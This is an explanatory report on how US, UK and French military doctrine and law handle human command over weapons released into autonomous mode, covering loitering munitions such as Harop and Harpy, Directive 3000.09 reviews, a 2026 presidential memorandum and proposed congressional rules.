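# Keeping command over weapons released into autonomous mode: military doctrine and practice

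## What it means to release a weapon into autonomous mode

Under DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Defense Department policy commonly called Directive 3000.09, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. A group of governmental experts (GGE) discusses lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. Its working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), similarly describes weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

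Such weapons already exist, and some are old and crude. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts mines among them in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), although the Pentagon leaves mines out of its directive. The ICRC also counts the close-in weapons that defend ships against incoming missiles, the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle, and certain loitering munitions, which are expendable armed drones that wait over an area and then dive on a target. None of these needs artificial intelligence. After a person switches the weapon on, it attacks if a sensor picks up heat, movement, a shape or a radar signal in the surroundings that matches a stored "target profile".

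By the ICRC's account, armed forces mostly use these weapons against targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, where there are no civilians, and an operator almost always watches in real time. The ICRC warns that these practices are loosening. A recent example is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition from 2025 that Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, in the online law and security journal Just Security, it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator.

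Autonomous operation is just one of several settings on many weapons. Releasing a weapon into autonomous mode means launching it in that setting or switching it to that setting during flight.

### From the order to the impact

The Harop, a loitering munition that Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) unveiled in 2009, is a useful example because its operator retains some control for so long. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) reconstructs from public sources how a crew uses it.

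The first decision comes years before any crew handles the weapon, when a government approves its design. The design determines what commanders can do later, including whether the munition has a link through which anyone can stop it. On the day of the release, a commander with engagement authority (the power to order or permit an attack) authorises it. The crew then limits where the weapon will search. They programme the Harop, for example, from a ground station to fly to a holding area and circle there.

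Operators supervise the Harop once it is in the air. A data link sends back video, and the operator can move the munition to a different area. When a possible target appears on the screen, the operator inspects it, judges whether force is appropriate and, if so, selects it. The Harop then tracks the target and dives. The operator can still abort the attack before impact and send the same munition in again. IAI's *HAROP* brochure (2025) advertises an operator "in the loop" and a capability to abort.

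The older Harpy, which Israel developed in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars, differs in that it requires nothing from the crew after launch. IAI calls it "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget" in its *HARPY* brochure (2025). Here too, somebody approves the design, somebody authorises the launch, and the crew chooses an area and the kind of radar signal to look for. The Harpy can then stay up for nine hours, and if it detects a matching radar, it can home in and destroy it without further human approval. If the enemy switches the radar off, the munition may break off its attack and go back to circling, but this is the result of the enemy's action rather than a decision by the crew.

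Both descriptions rely heavily on information from the manufacturer, and Bode and Watts caution that outsiders cannot verify when armed forces operate either weapon manually and when they let it operate autonomously. IAI also developed a data link for the Harpy in the early 2000s, so operators may be able to communicate with some Harpys after launch.

### Who picks the target

The Pentagon classifies weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may still find and rank possible targets, time the shot, and steer to impact by itself. The Harop is semi-autonomous when used as IAI advertises it.

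Whether an attack is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". The Pentagon means a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not a general class or a model of tank. An order to destroy *that column* therefore makes for a semi-autonomous attack, while an order to destroy any tank of that model in the valley makes for an autonomous one. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that its reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, because the group the human chose no longer exists as a group and the Pentagon has not specified how tightly bounded such a group must be.

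An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon selects its own targets but is designed to let the operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Close-in weapons on ships commonly work this way. The Pentagon classifies operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, which makes sense because they can fire without the operator's approval.

Outside the Pentagon, people instead say a weapon has a *human in the loop* if a person must approve each attack, and a *human on the loop* if a person watches and can stop an attack. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones.

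The two vocabularies match only roughly, and neither guarantees that anyone can abort an attack. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category includes fire-and-forget homing missiles, where a person chooses the target but may have no further influence. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep chasing a target the operator had selected even after the data connection failed. So a person "in" the loop may be unable to stop an attack in its last seconds, even though a person "on" the loop may be able to halt one whose target they did not choose.

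A weapon's category can also change without any change to its hardware. IAI sells a smaller munition, the Mini Harpy, which combines the Harpy's radar seeker with a camera like the Harop's. On its product page, IAI offers "man in the loop" or fully autonomous operation as an option. If an operator picks each target, the Mini Harpy is a semi-autonomous weapon. If it flies in autonomous mode while an operator watches and can call off the dive, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If the link then fails, or nobody is watching, it is in practice an autonomous weapon without supervision. When IAI announced the Mini Harpy, Janes quoted the company as promising operators control "up to the last moment", but that control depends on a working link and an attentive operator.

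The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, and semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone with the ability to act alone but without permission to do so arguably fits both definitions. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, which appears able to run a whole mission by itself. Only system settings and procedure keep it semi-autonomous. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each attack.

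This also makes it hard to establish afterwards which mode a weapon was in. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya engaging retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputed this, saying that a human operator carries out the drone's strike missions.

"Autonomous" also has an older meaning in military manuals, which is easily confused with the newer one. In DoD's *JP 3-01*, the American joint doctrine on air and missile threats, an air-defence unit is in "autonomous operation" when it has lost all communications with higher headquarters and its commander has to take full responsibility for its weapons and for engaging hostile targets. The unit is operating independently of headquarters, but an officer on the spot still decides what to shoot at. When a weapon in autonomous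 mode loses contact, no officer is on the spot to take over that authority.

### Weapons that nobody can call back

Soldiers have long used weapons that they cannot recall after release. A gun crew cannot control a shell once it leaves the barrel. Many torpedoes run without a guidance wire, and some cruise missiles fly to their coordinates with no link for diverting them. Bode and Watts note that many traditional missiles, unlike loitering munitions, do not let the operator call off a strike. The finality of release is therefore an old problem, and on that measure alone the Harop, a loitering munition, would be an improvement.

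An operator who releases a weapon into autonomous mode knows less about what it will strike, where and when, than a gun crew firing a shell. The crew fires at a place and the shell lands on or near it soon afterwards, so someone has decided to strike that place at roughly that time. The facts can change while the shell is in the air, but there is little time for that. A homing missile leaves slightly more undecided at launch because its seeker selects what to steer towards, though it can search only briefly and over a small area.

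The Harpy's crew makes a much vaguer decision, that any radar of a certain kind in a certain area is a proper target at any time over several hours. They know what kind of object they are attacking but not which one. According to the ICRC, the user of such a weapon cannot determine in advance whom or what it will strike, or exactly when or where.

That changes the job of the person giving the order. The gun crew's commander has to be right about one target. The Harpy's commander has to be right about every object that might fit the profile during the whole flight, including any that turn up after launch. The bigger the area and the longer the flight, the less anyone can foresee, and Bode and Watts, drawing on the campaign group Article 36, treat that as a direct loss of human control. (It is also why the size of the holding area, which sounds like a technicality, is really a decision about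 the use of force.)

Finality and ignorance are separate properties, and it is worth keeping them apart:

- A shell is final, but its crew knows what they are firing at.
- A Harop may leave the launcher with no target selected, but its operator chooses one later and can still change their mind.
- A Harpy, used as IAI advertises it, leaves with no particular target, and nobody needs to be there to stop it.

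Existing command practices work reasonably well for either property alone. The two together are much harder to manage, because no person decides whether to strike the particular thing the weapon hits.

### Limits before release, intervention after it

A commander can keep some control over such a weapon in two ways. *Prior limits* are set before release and include the area, the duration, the kinds of target and the conditions under which the weapon must break off. *Later intervention* is anything people can still do after release, such as redirecting the weapon, refusing an attack, aborting one or switching the weapon off. The two differ in when the human decides. If the Harpy breaks off hours into its flight because a radar has gone silent, that is a prior limit, because somebody built in the behaviour before release.

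Prior limits travel with the weapon, so they still apply when an enemy jams the data link, and they can take effect faster than any operator can act. But they cover only what somebody foresaw. If a civilian walks up to a radar after the launch, a limit on the search area does not protect that person, whereas an operator watching a video feed might see them and abort. Bode and Watts give this kind of change, in which a non-combatant enters the area after detection but before the strike, as the purpose of the abort function. Intervention depends, however, on the link, the operator's attention and the time left before impact.

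The central question about military doctrine is whether it requires that people be able to intervene after a weapon is released or accepts limits set before release as sufficient.

The 2023 US directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. A weapon can therefore comply either by stopping itself under a limit set beforehand or by returning to an operator, who must then intervene. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons likewise includes operator-supervised weapons but is not limited to them. However, the directive also repeats a Pentagon principle that people should be able to disengage or deactivate deployed AI systems that behave in unintended ways. It is not obvious whether this principle covers,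 for instance, a munition already in flight, or one like the early Harpy that needs no AI.

Opinion outside the United States is divided. The ICRC wants binding rules that require limits set in advance, together with supervision and timely intervention. Turkey's delegate took the opposite view at the CCW talks in September 2026, saying that references to control and human judgment in the experts' final report should not be taken to require constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use, according to a UN transcript. Another UN transcript records that the experts had adopted the report by consensus. In November, the treaty's review conference gave them two more years but did not settle whether the result will be binding, Anews reported.

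American planners, meanwhile, are preparing for humans to initiate fewer actions. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. It has not released the text, but Bloomberg's reporters reviewed it, and NDTV published their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised doctrine describes humans as initiating actions now, and anticipates systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It also allows that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

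## Approving the weapon: what the United States requires

An American weapon that chooses its own targets must satisfy Directive 3000.09 before troops may use it. The directive sets standards for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and three senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons twice. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. One provision firmly requires that a person be able to stop an attack, but it is in the glossary and applies only to weapons the Pentagon classes as operator-supervised.

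### Design limits and human intervention

The most quoted clause requires DoD to design its weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". DoD deliberately left this wording loose, and the attached glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

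This is also a rule about design. A weapon complies if it allows a commander to exercise judgment, and the commander may do all of that before release. Suppose an officer studies a valley, satisfies herself that only enemy radars are operating there, limits the flight to two hours and orders the launch. She has exercised judgment over the use of force even though she will never see the target. A separate clause requires whoever authorises, directs or operates the weapon to do so with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (orders stating when, where and against whom force may be used). Those duties might oblige somebody to keep watching in a particular case, but the clause does not generally require it.

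The clause on time and area is more concrete, but it sets no maximum for either. The weapon must stay within the limits that the commander and operator intend, so a nine-hour search of a whole district would comply if they intended it. The Pentagon requires testing to give only "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will keep to those limits.

Because a weapon that strays can comply by breaking off on its own instead of consulting its operator, this clause does not require human intervention. It does require that the weapon can tell when something has gone wrong. A munition can usually measure how long it has been flying and where it is. The clause also covers "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", however, and those can be much harder for a machine to check than a clock. (The 2012 version of the directive had a separate clause on lost links.)

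Operators must also have "clear procedures" to activate and deactivate the system's functions, along with feedback on its status. This comes closer to intervention, but the Pentagon does not specify how late the operator must be able to use those procedures. A ship's crew can switch off a gun while it is firing, but the crew of a munition without a link may be able to deactivate it only before launch. On a literal reading, clear procedures for doing that would be enough. The wording also allows a stricter reading, in which an off switch that stops working at launch defeats the clause's stated aim of helping operators make informed decisions about engaging targets.

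In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, which it calls "governable", is that people should be able to disengage or deactivate deployed AI systems. Of the general rules, this one comes closest to requiring that people be able to intervene after a weapon is released, but how close depends on what "deployed" means. If it refers to a type of weapon in service, a commander who grounds every munition of that type after a bad first strike has deactivated a deployed system, even though nobody stopped that strike.

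The definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon includes a firm requirement that operators be able to stop an engagement even when the weapon malfunctions. Developers do not have to build weapons of this kind, but supervised weapons used for certain defensive tasks skip the senior review. The Pentagon thus treats the ability to intervene mainly as a condition for a lighter approval process.

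All these weapons must also "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", which the glossary defines to include human error, bad software, jamming, decoys and degraded communications. The Pentagon defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission, so officials who approve a weapon accept some rate of mistaken attacks in advance. The definition expressly excludes achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything.

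### Who signs, and when

The senior review takes place before "formal development" and again before "fielding". The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The third signature comes from the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development, and from the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. The weapon does not proceed to the next stage unless these officials approve it. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports their review.

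Formal development begins fairly late, after a preliminary design review or, in the biggest programmes, at an equivalent milestone. Engineers can therefore do a good deal of early work on an autonomous weapon before any of these officials sees it. The broad definition of "fielding" includes sending a prototype into operational use, so a service cannot avoid the second review by calling its weapon an experiment.

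Before development, the officials check mostly designs and plans. They verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon will stay within its set time and area or else break off or consult an operator, and that the way it selects and attacks targets accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target. They also review its protection against tampering and hacking, its test plans, and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that tests have covered realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators and commanders must have training that explains what the weapon can and cannot do. Somebody must be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the manner of use that could cause failures, and the legal review must be complete.

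Neither checklist has a separate item for the ability to abort an attack in progress. The checklists cover it only to the extent that officials read it into the deactivation procedures or the governable principle.

Four categories of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment as opposed to people;
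- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again against materiel targets only;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets (jamming would be an obvious case).

These weapons still have to pass ordinary acquisition approval, testing and legal review. The two defensive categories seem to be exempt because a missile leaves no time for permission, the weapon is shooting at objects, and an operator can stop it. The sorting process is less comfortable, because the organisation that wants a weapon makes the first decision about whether outsiders should examine it. The armed services, or whichever agency is buying the weapon, submit the weapons that need senior approval and must document why a weapon falls within an exemption. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs the review when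 a service asks it to.

An approval also covers only certain uses. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. If a weapon did not go through the review, commanders in the field need specific approval to use or modify it for anything outside the four categories.

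In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who sign off in the two rounds may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers the approvals and the checklists. The weapon must still meet the general clauses on judgment, time and area, testing and the law of war, but no senior official has to verify that it does.

Three recent defence acts require the Pentagon to keep Congress informed, according to the Congressional Research Service. The defence secretary must tell the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why it was made. The secretary must also report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal year 2026 added a requirement to notify Congress of any waiver, but none of these requirements lets Congress veto a weapon.

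### Two weapons in the review

A gun that defends a warship against incoming missiles, and that the crew can halt, does not need an under secretary's approval. It falls under the exemption for defending crewed platforms because it selects only objects as targets, responds to time-critical attacks and protects a ship with people on board. The navy documents its reasoning, tests the gun, has its lawyers review it and buys it in the ordinary way.

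Small changes would alter the result. On an uncrewed vessel, the same gun would fall under the exemption for autonomous vehicles and vessels. If the designers removed the crew's ability to halt it, or the navy wanted it to fire at people, neither defensive exemption would apply and the gun would have to go to senior review.

An offensive loitering munition that hunts air-defence radars, as the Harpy does, fits none of the exemptions, because it is lethal and no operator picks its targets. Adding a video link and an abort button would not exempt it, because supervised weapons are exempt only for defensive use.

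Before development, the munition's sponsors could argue that the commander exercises judgment by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of radar, and that a programmed boundary and a timer keep the munition within those limits. Before fielding, they would need tests against an enemy who uses decoys and switches radars off, a finished legal review, and training that shows crews what the seeker can mistake for a target. Probably no item on either checklist rules out a munition just because it lacks a link. If the seeker used AI, however, officials would also have to decide what "governable" means for a weapon that nobody can reach after launch, and they could reasonably refuse approval because it does not meet that requirement.

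If the sponsors instead built a version in which an operator selects every target, it would be semi-autonomous and would skip the review. A munition with both autonomous and operator-controlled modes would need the review, even if commanders planned to use only the operator-controlled one. If a software update later added an autonomous mode to the semi-autonomous version, the Pentagon would treat it as a modified weapon that needs the full review.

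### What the public can learn about reviews

Almost nothing is public about how the review works in practice. The Congressional Research Service's primer names no weapon that passed or failed, and it reports that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing, or has already developed, lethal autonomous weapons. The annual reports to the defence committees should contain more. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon, or whether the armed services use the exemptions for most of their weapons.

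In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey that gives some indirect evidence of how Pentagon developers treat the principles behind the directive. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different weapon or tool that uses AI, out of more than 300 such projects at the Pentagon. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the teams had taken at least first steps towards following six tenets for responsible AI, which the Pentagon set out in 2021 and developed from its ethical principles. But four officials said that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

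The sample was tiny, some projects were at an early stage, and they included tools for processing surveillance, so this did not test the senior review. Still, the answer about monitoring is a bad sign, because monitoring is one of the things senior officials must verify before an autonomous weapon enters service. The GAO also found that the division responsible for teaching the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, and that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

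### The dispute over the "loop"

The Congressional Research Service states that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The policy does require human judgment over the use of force, which the Service explains as broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

On this view, the phrase human "in the loop" is misleading because it suggests that somebody approves or rejects each attack at a single moment, whereas the Pentagon spreads human decisions over design, approval, planning and the order to launch. Directive 3000.09 never uses the word "loop". The phrase can also sound like a policy commitment. In June 2026, when Bloomberg asked about the revised targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions",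 according to NDTV. The directive does not require this, whether or not it describes current practice.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, wants "meaningful human control" over them. It prefers "control" to "judgment" because it considers control the stronger idea and one that includes judgment. For example, an officer's judgment may be excellent when she launches a munition at a radar in a valley, but if a bus stops beside the radar an hour later, she has no control over the strike.

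The Congressional Research Service reads the policy correctly, and Human Rights Watch need not dispute that reading, since its complaint is that the policy permits too much. Defenders can answer that tight limits on area and time provide some control, and that requiring constant control would rule out the weapons' main military use, which is operating where communications are poor or absent. That is a serious point, but it would be stronger if the policy defined "appropriate", because outsiders cannot measure any weapon against a standard that adjusts to each one. The Arms Control Association, in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), likewise notes that the term has lacked a clear definition.

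### The revision that the White House ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered it to review the directive every year after that. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which is to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers" while requiring that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

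The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is stronger than the governable principle in requiring monitoring. Nobody can monitor a munition that sends nothing back, so a strict reading would count against AI weapons without a link. The definition is weaker in that corrective action need not mean stopping an attack, and could mean sending a second munition or fixing the software the following week. It also does not specify who must be able to act, or how fast. Its effect will therefore depend a good deal on how the Pentagon writes the term into the new directive.

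The memorandum also requires government agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It was issued a few months after a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. These rules don't stop an operator or commander from deactivating a weapon, but they take that power away from the manufacturer, which makes sense if the aim is to protect the chain of command. They also remove one outside party that might have stopped a misbehaving system when the military did not.

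Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected within a week. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he warned that if the update weakened the safeguards or disrupted rigorous reviews, weapons might hit American troops, allies or civilians. He asked whether 90 days left enough time to analyse that danger. He also argued that an ally might restrict American access to its territory or airspace after such an incident, and that an enemy who understood this could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. Gallego asked Hegseth six questions, including how the Pentagon would guard against such manipulation and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their soil.

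The timetable gives some support to his worry about testing. The White House wanted the new directive within 90 days but allowed 120 days for standard methods of testing and evaluating AI in national security, so the rules for approving weapons were due a month before the methods for testing them.

By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new directive. It may have signed one without publishing it. The law requires it to tell only the defence committees when it changes Directive 3000.09, and it revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

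Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new four-star Pentagon command for drones and other autonomous systems should begin operating by October 2027. Officials want it to have some of the powers of an armed service, including over acquisition. That would create a gap in the 2023 directive, which lists the organisations that submit weapons for senior review (the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies) but predates the new command. The command's weapons would still need approval, but the directive does not specify who would have to request it.

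### The Senate committee's bill

Congress may write some of these rules into law, which would prevent the Pentagon from revising them on its own. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would codify the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons and set up a central store of incident reports (Breaking Defense, 2026). The committee wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these weapons, and the draft is not meant to hold them back.

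The committee would go further than the directive on intervention, however. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text would require supervision by human operators, methods for intervention or termination, a fail-safe that enables manual control, enough data for controllers to monitor the weapon, and records of how it selected its targets. A munition that nobody can reach after launch would have trouble meeting those requirements. The draft also bans AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Its ban on autonomous lethal force is weaker than it sounds, because it applies only to force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), and the Pentagon never defined that phrase.

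The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced two days earlier, though the details may differ. The Coons-Reed bill would require personnel to "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons after deployment. It would also reword the governable principle so that *human operators* must keep a means to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in an unintended or illegal way. Approvals would lapse after three years.

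Other parts of the Coons-Reed bill are looser, or odd. The Under Secretary for Policy would no longer sign approvals, and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would run both reviews, consulting the vice chairman before fielding. The bill sets out two "levels of human judgment" but defines them by how dangerous a failure would be, without stating what a person must do at either level. The directive requires a weapon to break off or consult its operator if it cannot keep to its limits on time and area. The bill appears to apply that requirement only to weapons that were not designed to keep to those limits, so a weapon designed to stay inside its area might not need a fallback if it strays.

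The bill would also create an exception for weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The defense secretary would have to find such a weapon safer and more reliable for its purpose than the supervised alternatives and then notify the defense committees. If no committee objected within 30 days, the weapon would be exempt from the bill's requirements, including the one on human intervention. This would at least give Congress a veto it now lacks over the weapons for which a veto would matter most.

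The committee would have the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation ensure that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts. Much would depend on this testing, and the director's office may not have the means to do it. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

The bill had not become law by early December. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In the Senate, a vote to open debate on the committee's version had failed on 14 July, mainly because Democrats objected to the war in Iran. Staff of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both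 versions expire and the work starts again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate's autonomous-weapons rules, is in line to chair the committee that would write the Senate's next version.

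## What other governments and NATO require

The British defence ministry accepts limits set before a weapon's release as a form of human control, and its rules do not require that people always be able to stop the weapon afterwards. France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the defence minister, does not call for this either, and recommends emergency deactivation only "if necessary". China has proposed the stricter rule that people must be able to suspend an acceptable autonomous weapon at any time, but it did so in a diplomatic paper, which is not an order to Chinese troops.

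### What London and Paris have renounced

Britain and France have both renounced fully autonomous weapons, but they use the term for something much rarer than what the Pentagon defines as autonomous. Their renunciations probably don't cover the Harpy, which meets the Pentagon's definition because it finds and attacks radars without any human decision after launch.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People could provide that involvement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating parameters. An officer who confines a munition to one valley for two hours has set its parameters. If that is enough for the context, the munition is not fully autonomous in the British sense, even though nobody picks its targets or can call it back.

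In 2024 the United Kingdom gave the UN a slightly longer definition, which also covers weapons that operate outside human responsibility. That addition rules out very little, since a government can always name someone as responsible.

The ministry prefers to judge each weapon separately and has resisted a more fixed approach. When a House of Lords committee pressed it, the government replied that basing a treaty ban on a definition of these weapons would threaten British defence interests while potential adversaries made no similar commitments, according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*. The campaign group Article 36, in *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, welcomed the admission that there is a line machines should not cross but complained that the policy lacked detail. Richard Moyes, who co-founded Article 36, sat on the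 ministry's outside AI ethics panel at the time, but the ministry says the panel took no part in making the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

In January 2020 France's defence minister asked the Defence Ethics Committee for advice, which it gave in its *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021). The committee reserves the term *lethal autonomous weapon system* for a weapon whose programming lets it change its own rules of operation, especially its rules for engaging targets, beyond the framework people set for it. Such a weapon can also act without a human commander assessing the situation. The committee wants France never to use, manufacture or export one.

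It would permit what it calls a *partially autonomous lethal weapon system*. A commander assesses the situation, then assigns the weapon its tasks, which may include identifying, classifying and engaging targets. These tasks are limited in time and space and subject to set conditions. The weapon must have safeguards against failure and misuse, and against commanders neglecting their duties to assess the situation and report.

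The Harpy follows a stored profile and cannot rewrite it, so it is permitted under the French distinction. "Partially autonomous" in French usage therefore covers many weapons that the Pentagon would simply call autonomous. The Harpy may not even count as partially autonomous. The committee considers a naval mine that detects a warship a simple mechanism that is merely "automated", and an old radar seeker is arguably not much more sophisticated.

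Two French members of parliament had used a wider definition in July 2020, covering weapons that choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. That is nearly the American definition, and the Harpy would probably meet it. The committee notes that most campaigners favour broad definitions, while the major military powers, including France, favour restrictive ones. The powers' preference is easy to understand, because France's joint doctrine centre applies "fully autonomous" to systems that do not yet exist, and an army loses nothing today by giving those up.

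The narrow French definition still excludes a weapon that decides for itself mid-mission that it may attack a new kind of target. The committee also suggests keeping machine learning off-line, so that people retain control over the data and over changes to the system. But it concedes that commanders might, in exceptional cases, accept a weapon overriding its specifications because this gave them an advantage. It therefore wants the boundary to depend on technical and organisational safeguards, such as certification, and not just on proper use.

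### Whether anyone must be able to stop it

The British ministry argues against a general duty to supervise. It believes that people can exert "satisfactory and rigorous human control" without always watching in real time, and that requiring real-time supervision could needlessly hamper operations. It gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a human could react.

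The example is a good reason for letting a weapon fire without permission, but it doesn't show that nobody needs to be able to switch the weapon off. The ship's crew might be too slow to approve the first shot but quick enough to prevent later ones. The example also has little bearing on a munition that circles for hours, because a person has plenty of time to intervene and the obstacle is usually the data link.

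Britain's detailed rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, which covers everything from personnel software to weapons. It requires project teams to constrain or bound an AI system's behaviour so that they can better quantify its risks, but no clause requires an abort function. The possible constraints it lists are geographical, temporal and functional, which are the kinds of limits a commander sets before release.

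Several other clauses come close to requiring intervention. Staff must monitor an AI system's performance and operating environment at an "appropriate" rate. They must halt deployment safely if the system is causing severe harm, and take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. A commander could satisfy these last two requirements, like the American principle on deactivating "deployed" systems, by grounding every remaining munition after one had hit the wrong target. If they also applied to a single munition already in the air, they would in effect require a way to abort its attack, and the ministry would presumably have stated such an expensive requirement more plainly.

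Project teams must also show that the AI behaves safely when it receives inputs outside the conditions they designed it for. They must consider carefully how the system should fail, and the ministry mentions both "fail safe" and "fail operational" as options. A munition that fails safe would normally break off its attack, while one that fails operational would carry on in some form. Either may be right for a particular weapon, but the ministry does not require a weapon to stop when it receives such inputs.

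The clause most favourable to intervention requires teams to analyse how work is divided between people and machines in every mode and level of autonomy, to ensure that humans remain accountable for, "and in control of, the effects of the system". The rules implement the 2022 policy, which treats preset parameters as one way of exercising control. So although the clause on its own would seem to rule out a munition that nobody can reach, a project team could reply that the commander controlled the effects by choosing the valley and the hours.

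The French committee comes closer to assuming that somebody can intervene. It recommends that only people in the chain of command be allowed to call off a mission, or to change its targets once it is under way. That rule would make little sense if missions usually could not be called off. Yet for equipment, the committee asks for mechanisms that preserve human control, "including emergency deactivation systems if necessary", and it describes a device for disabling the weapon as very important but only one of several possible safeguards.

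For cases where people need to take over, the committee's examples include constant communication with the weapon, tracking its position, a device that aborts the manoeuvre under way, and confirming an order by two different means. The committee also lists self-destruction if communication fails, adapted to the weapon's speed and surroundings. Self-destruction is a limit set in advance, since it works without a person.

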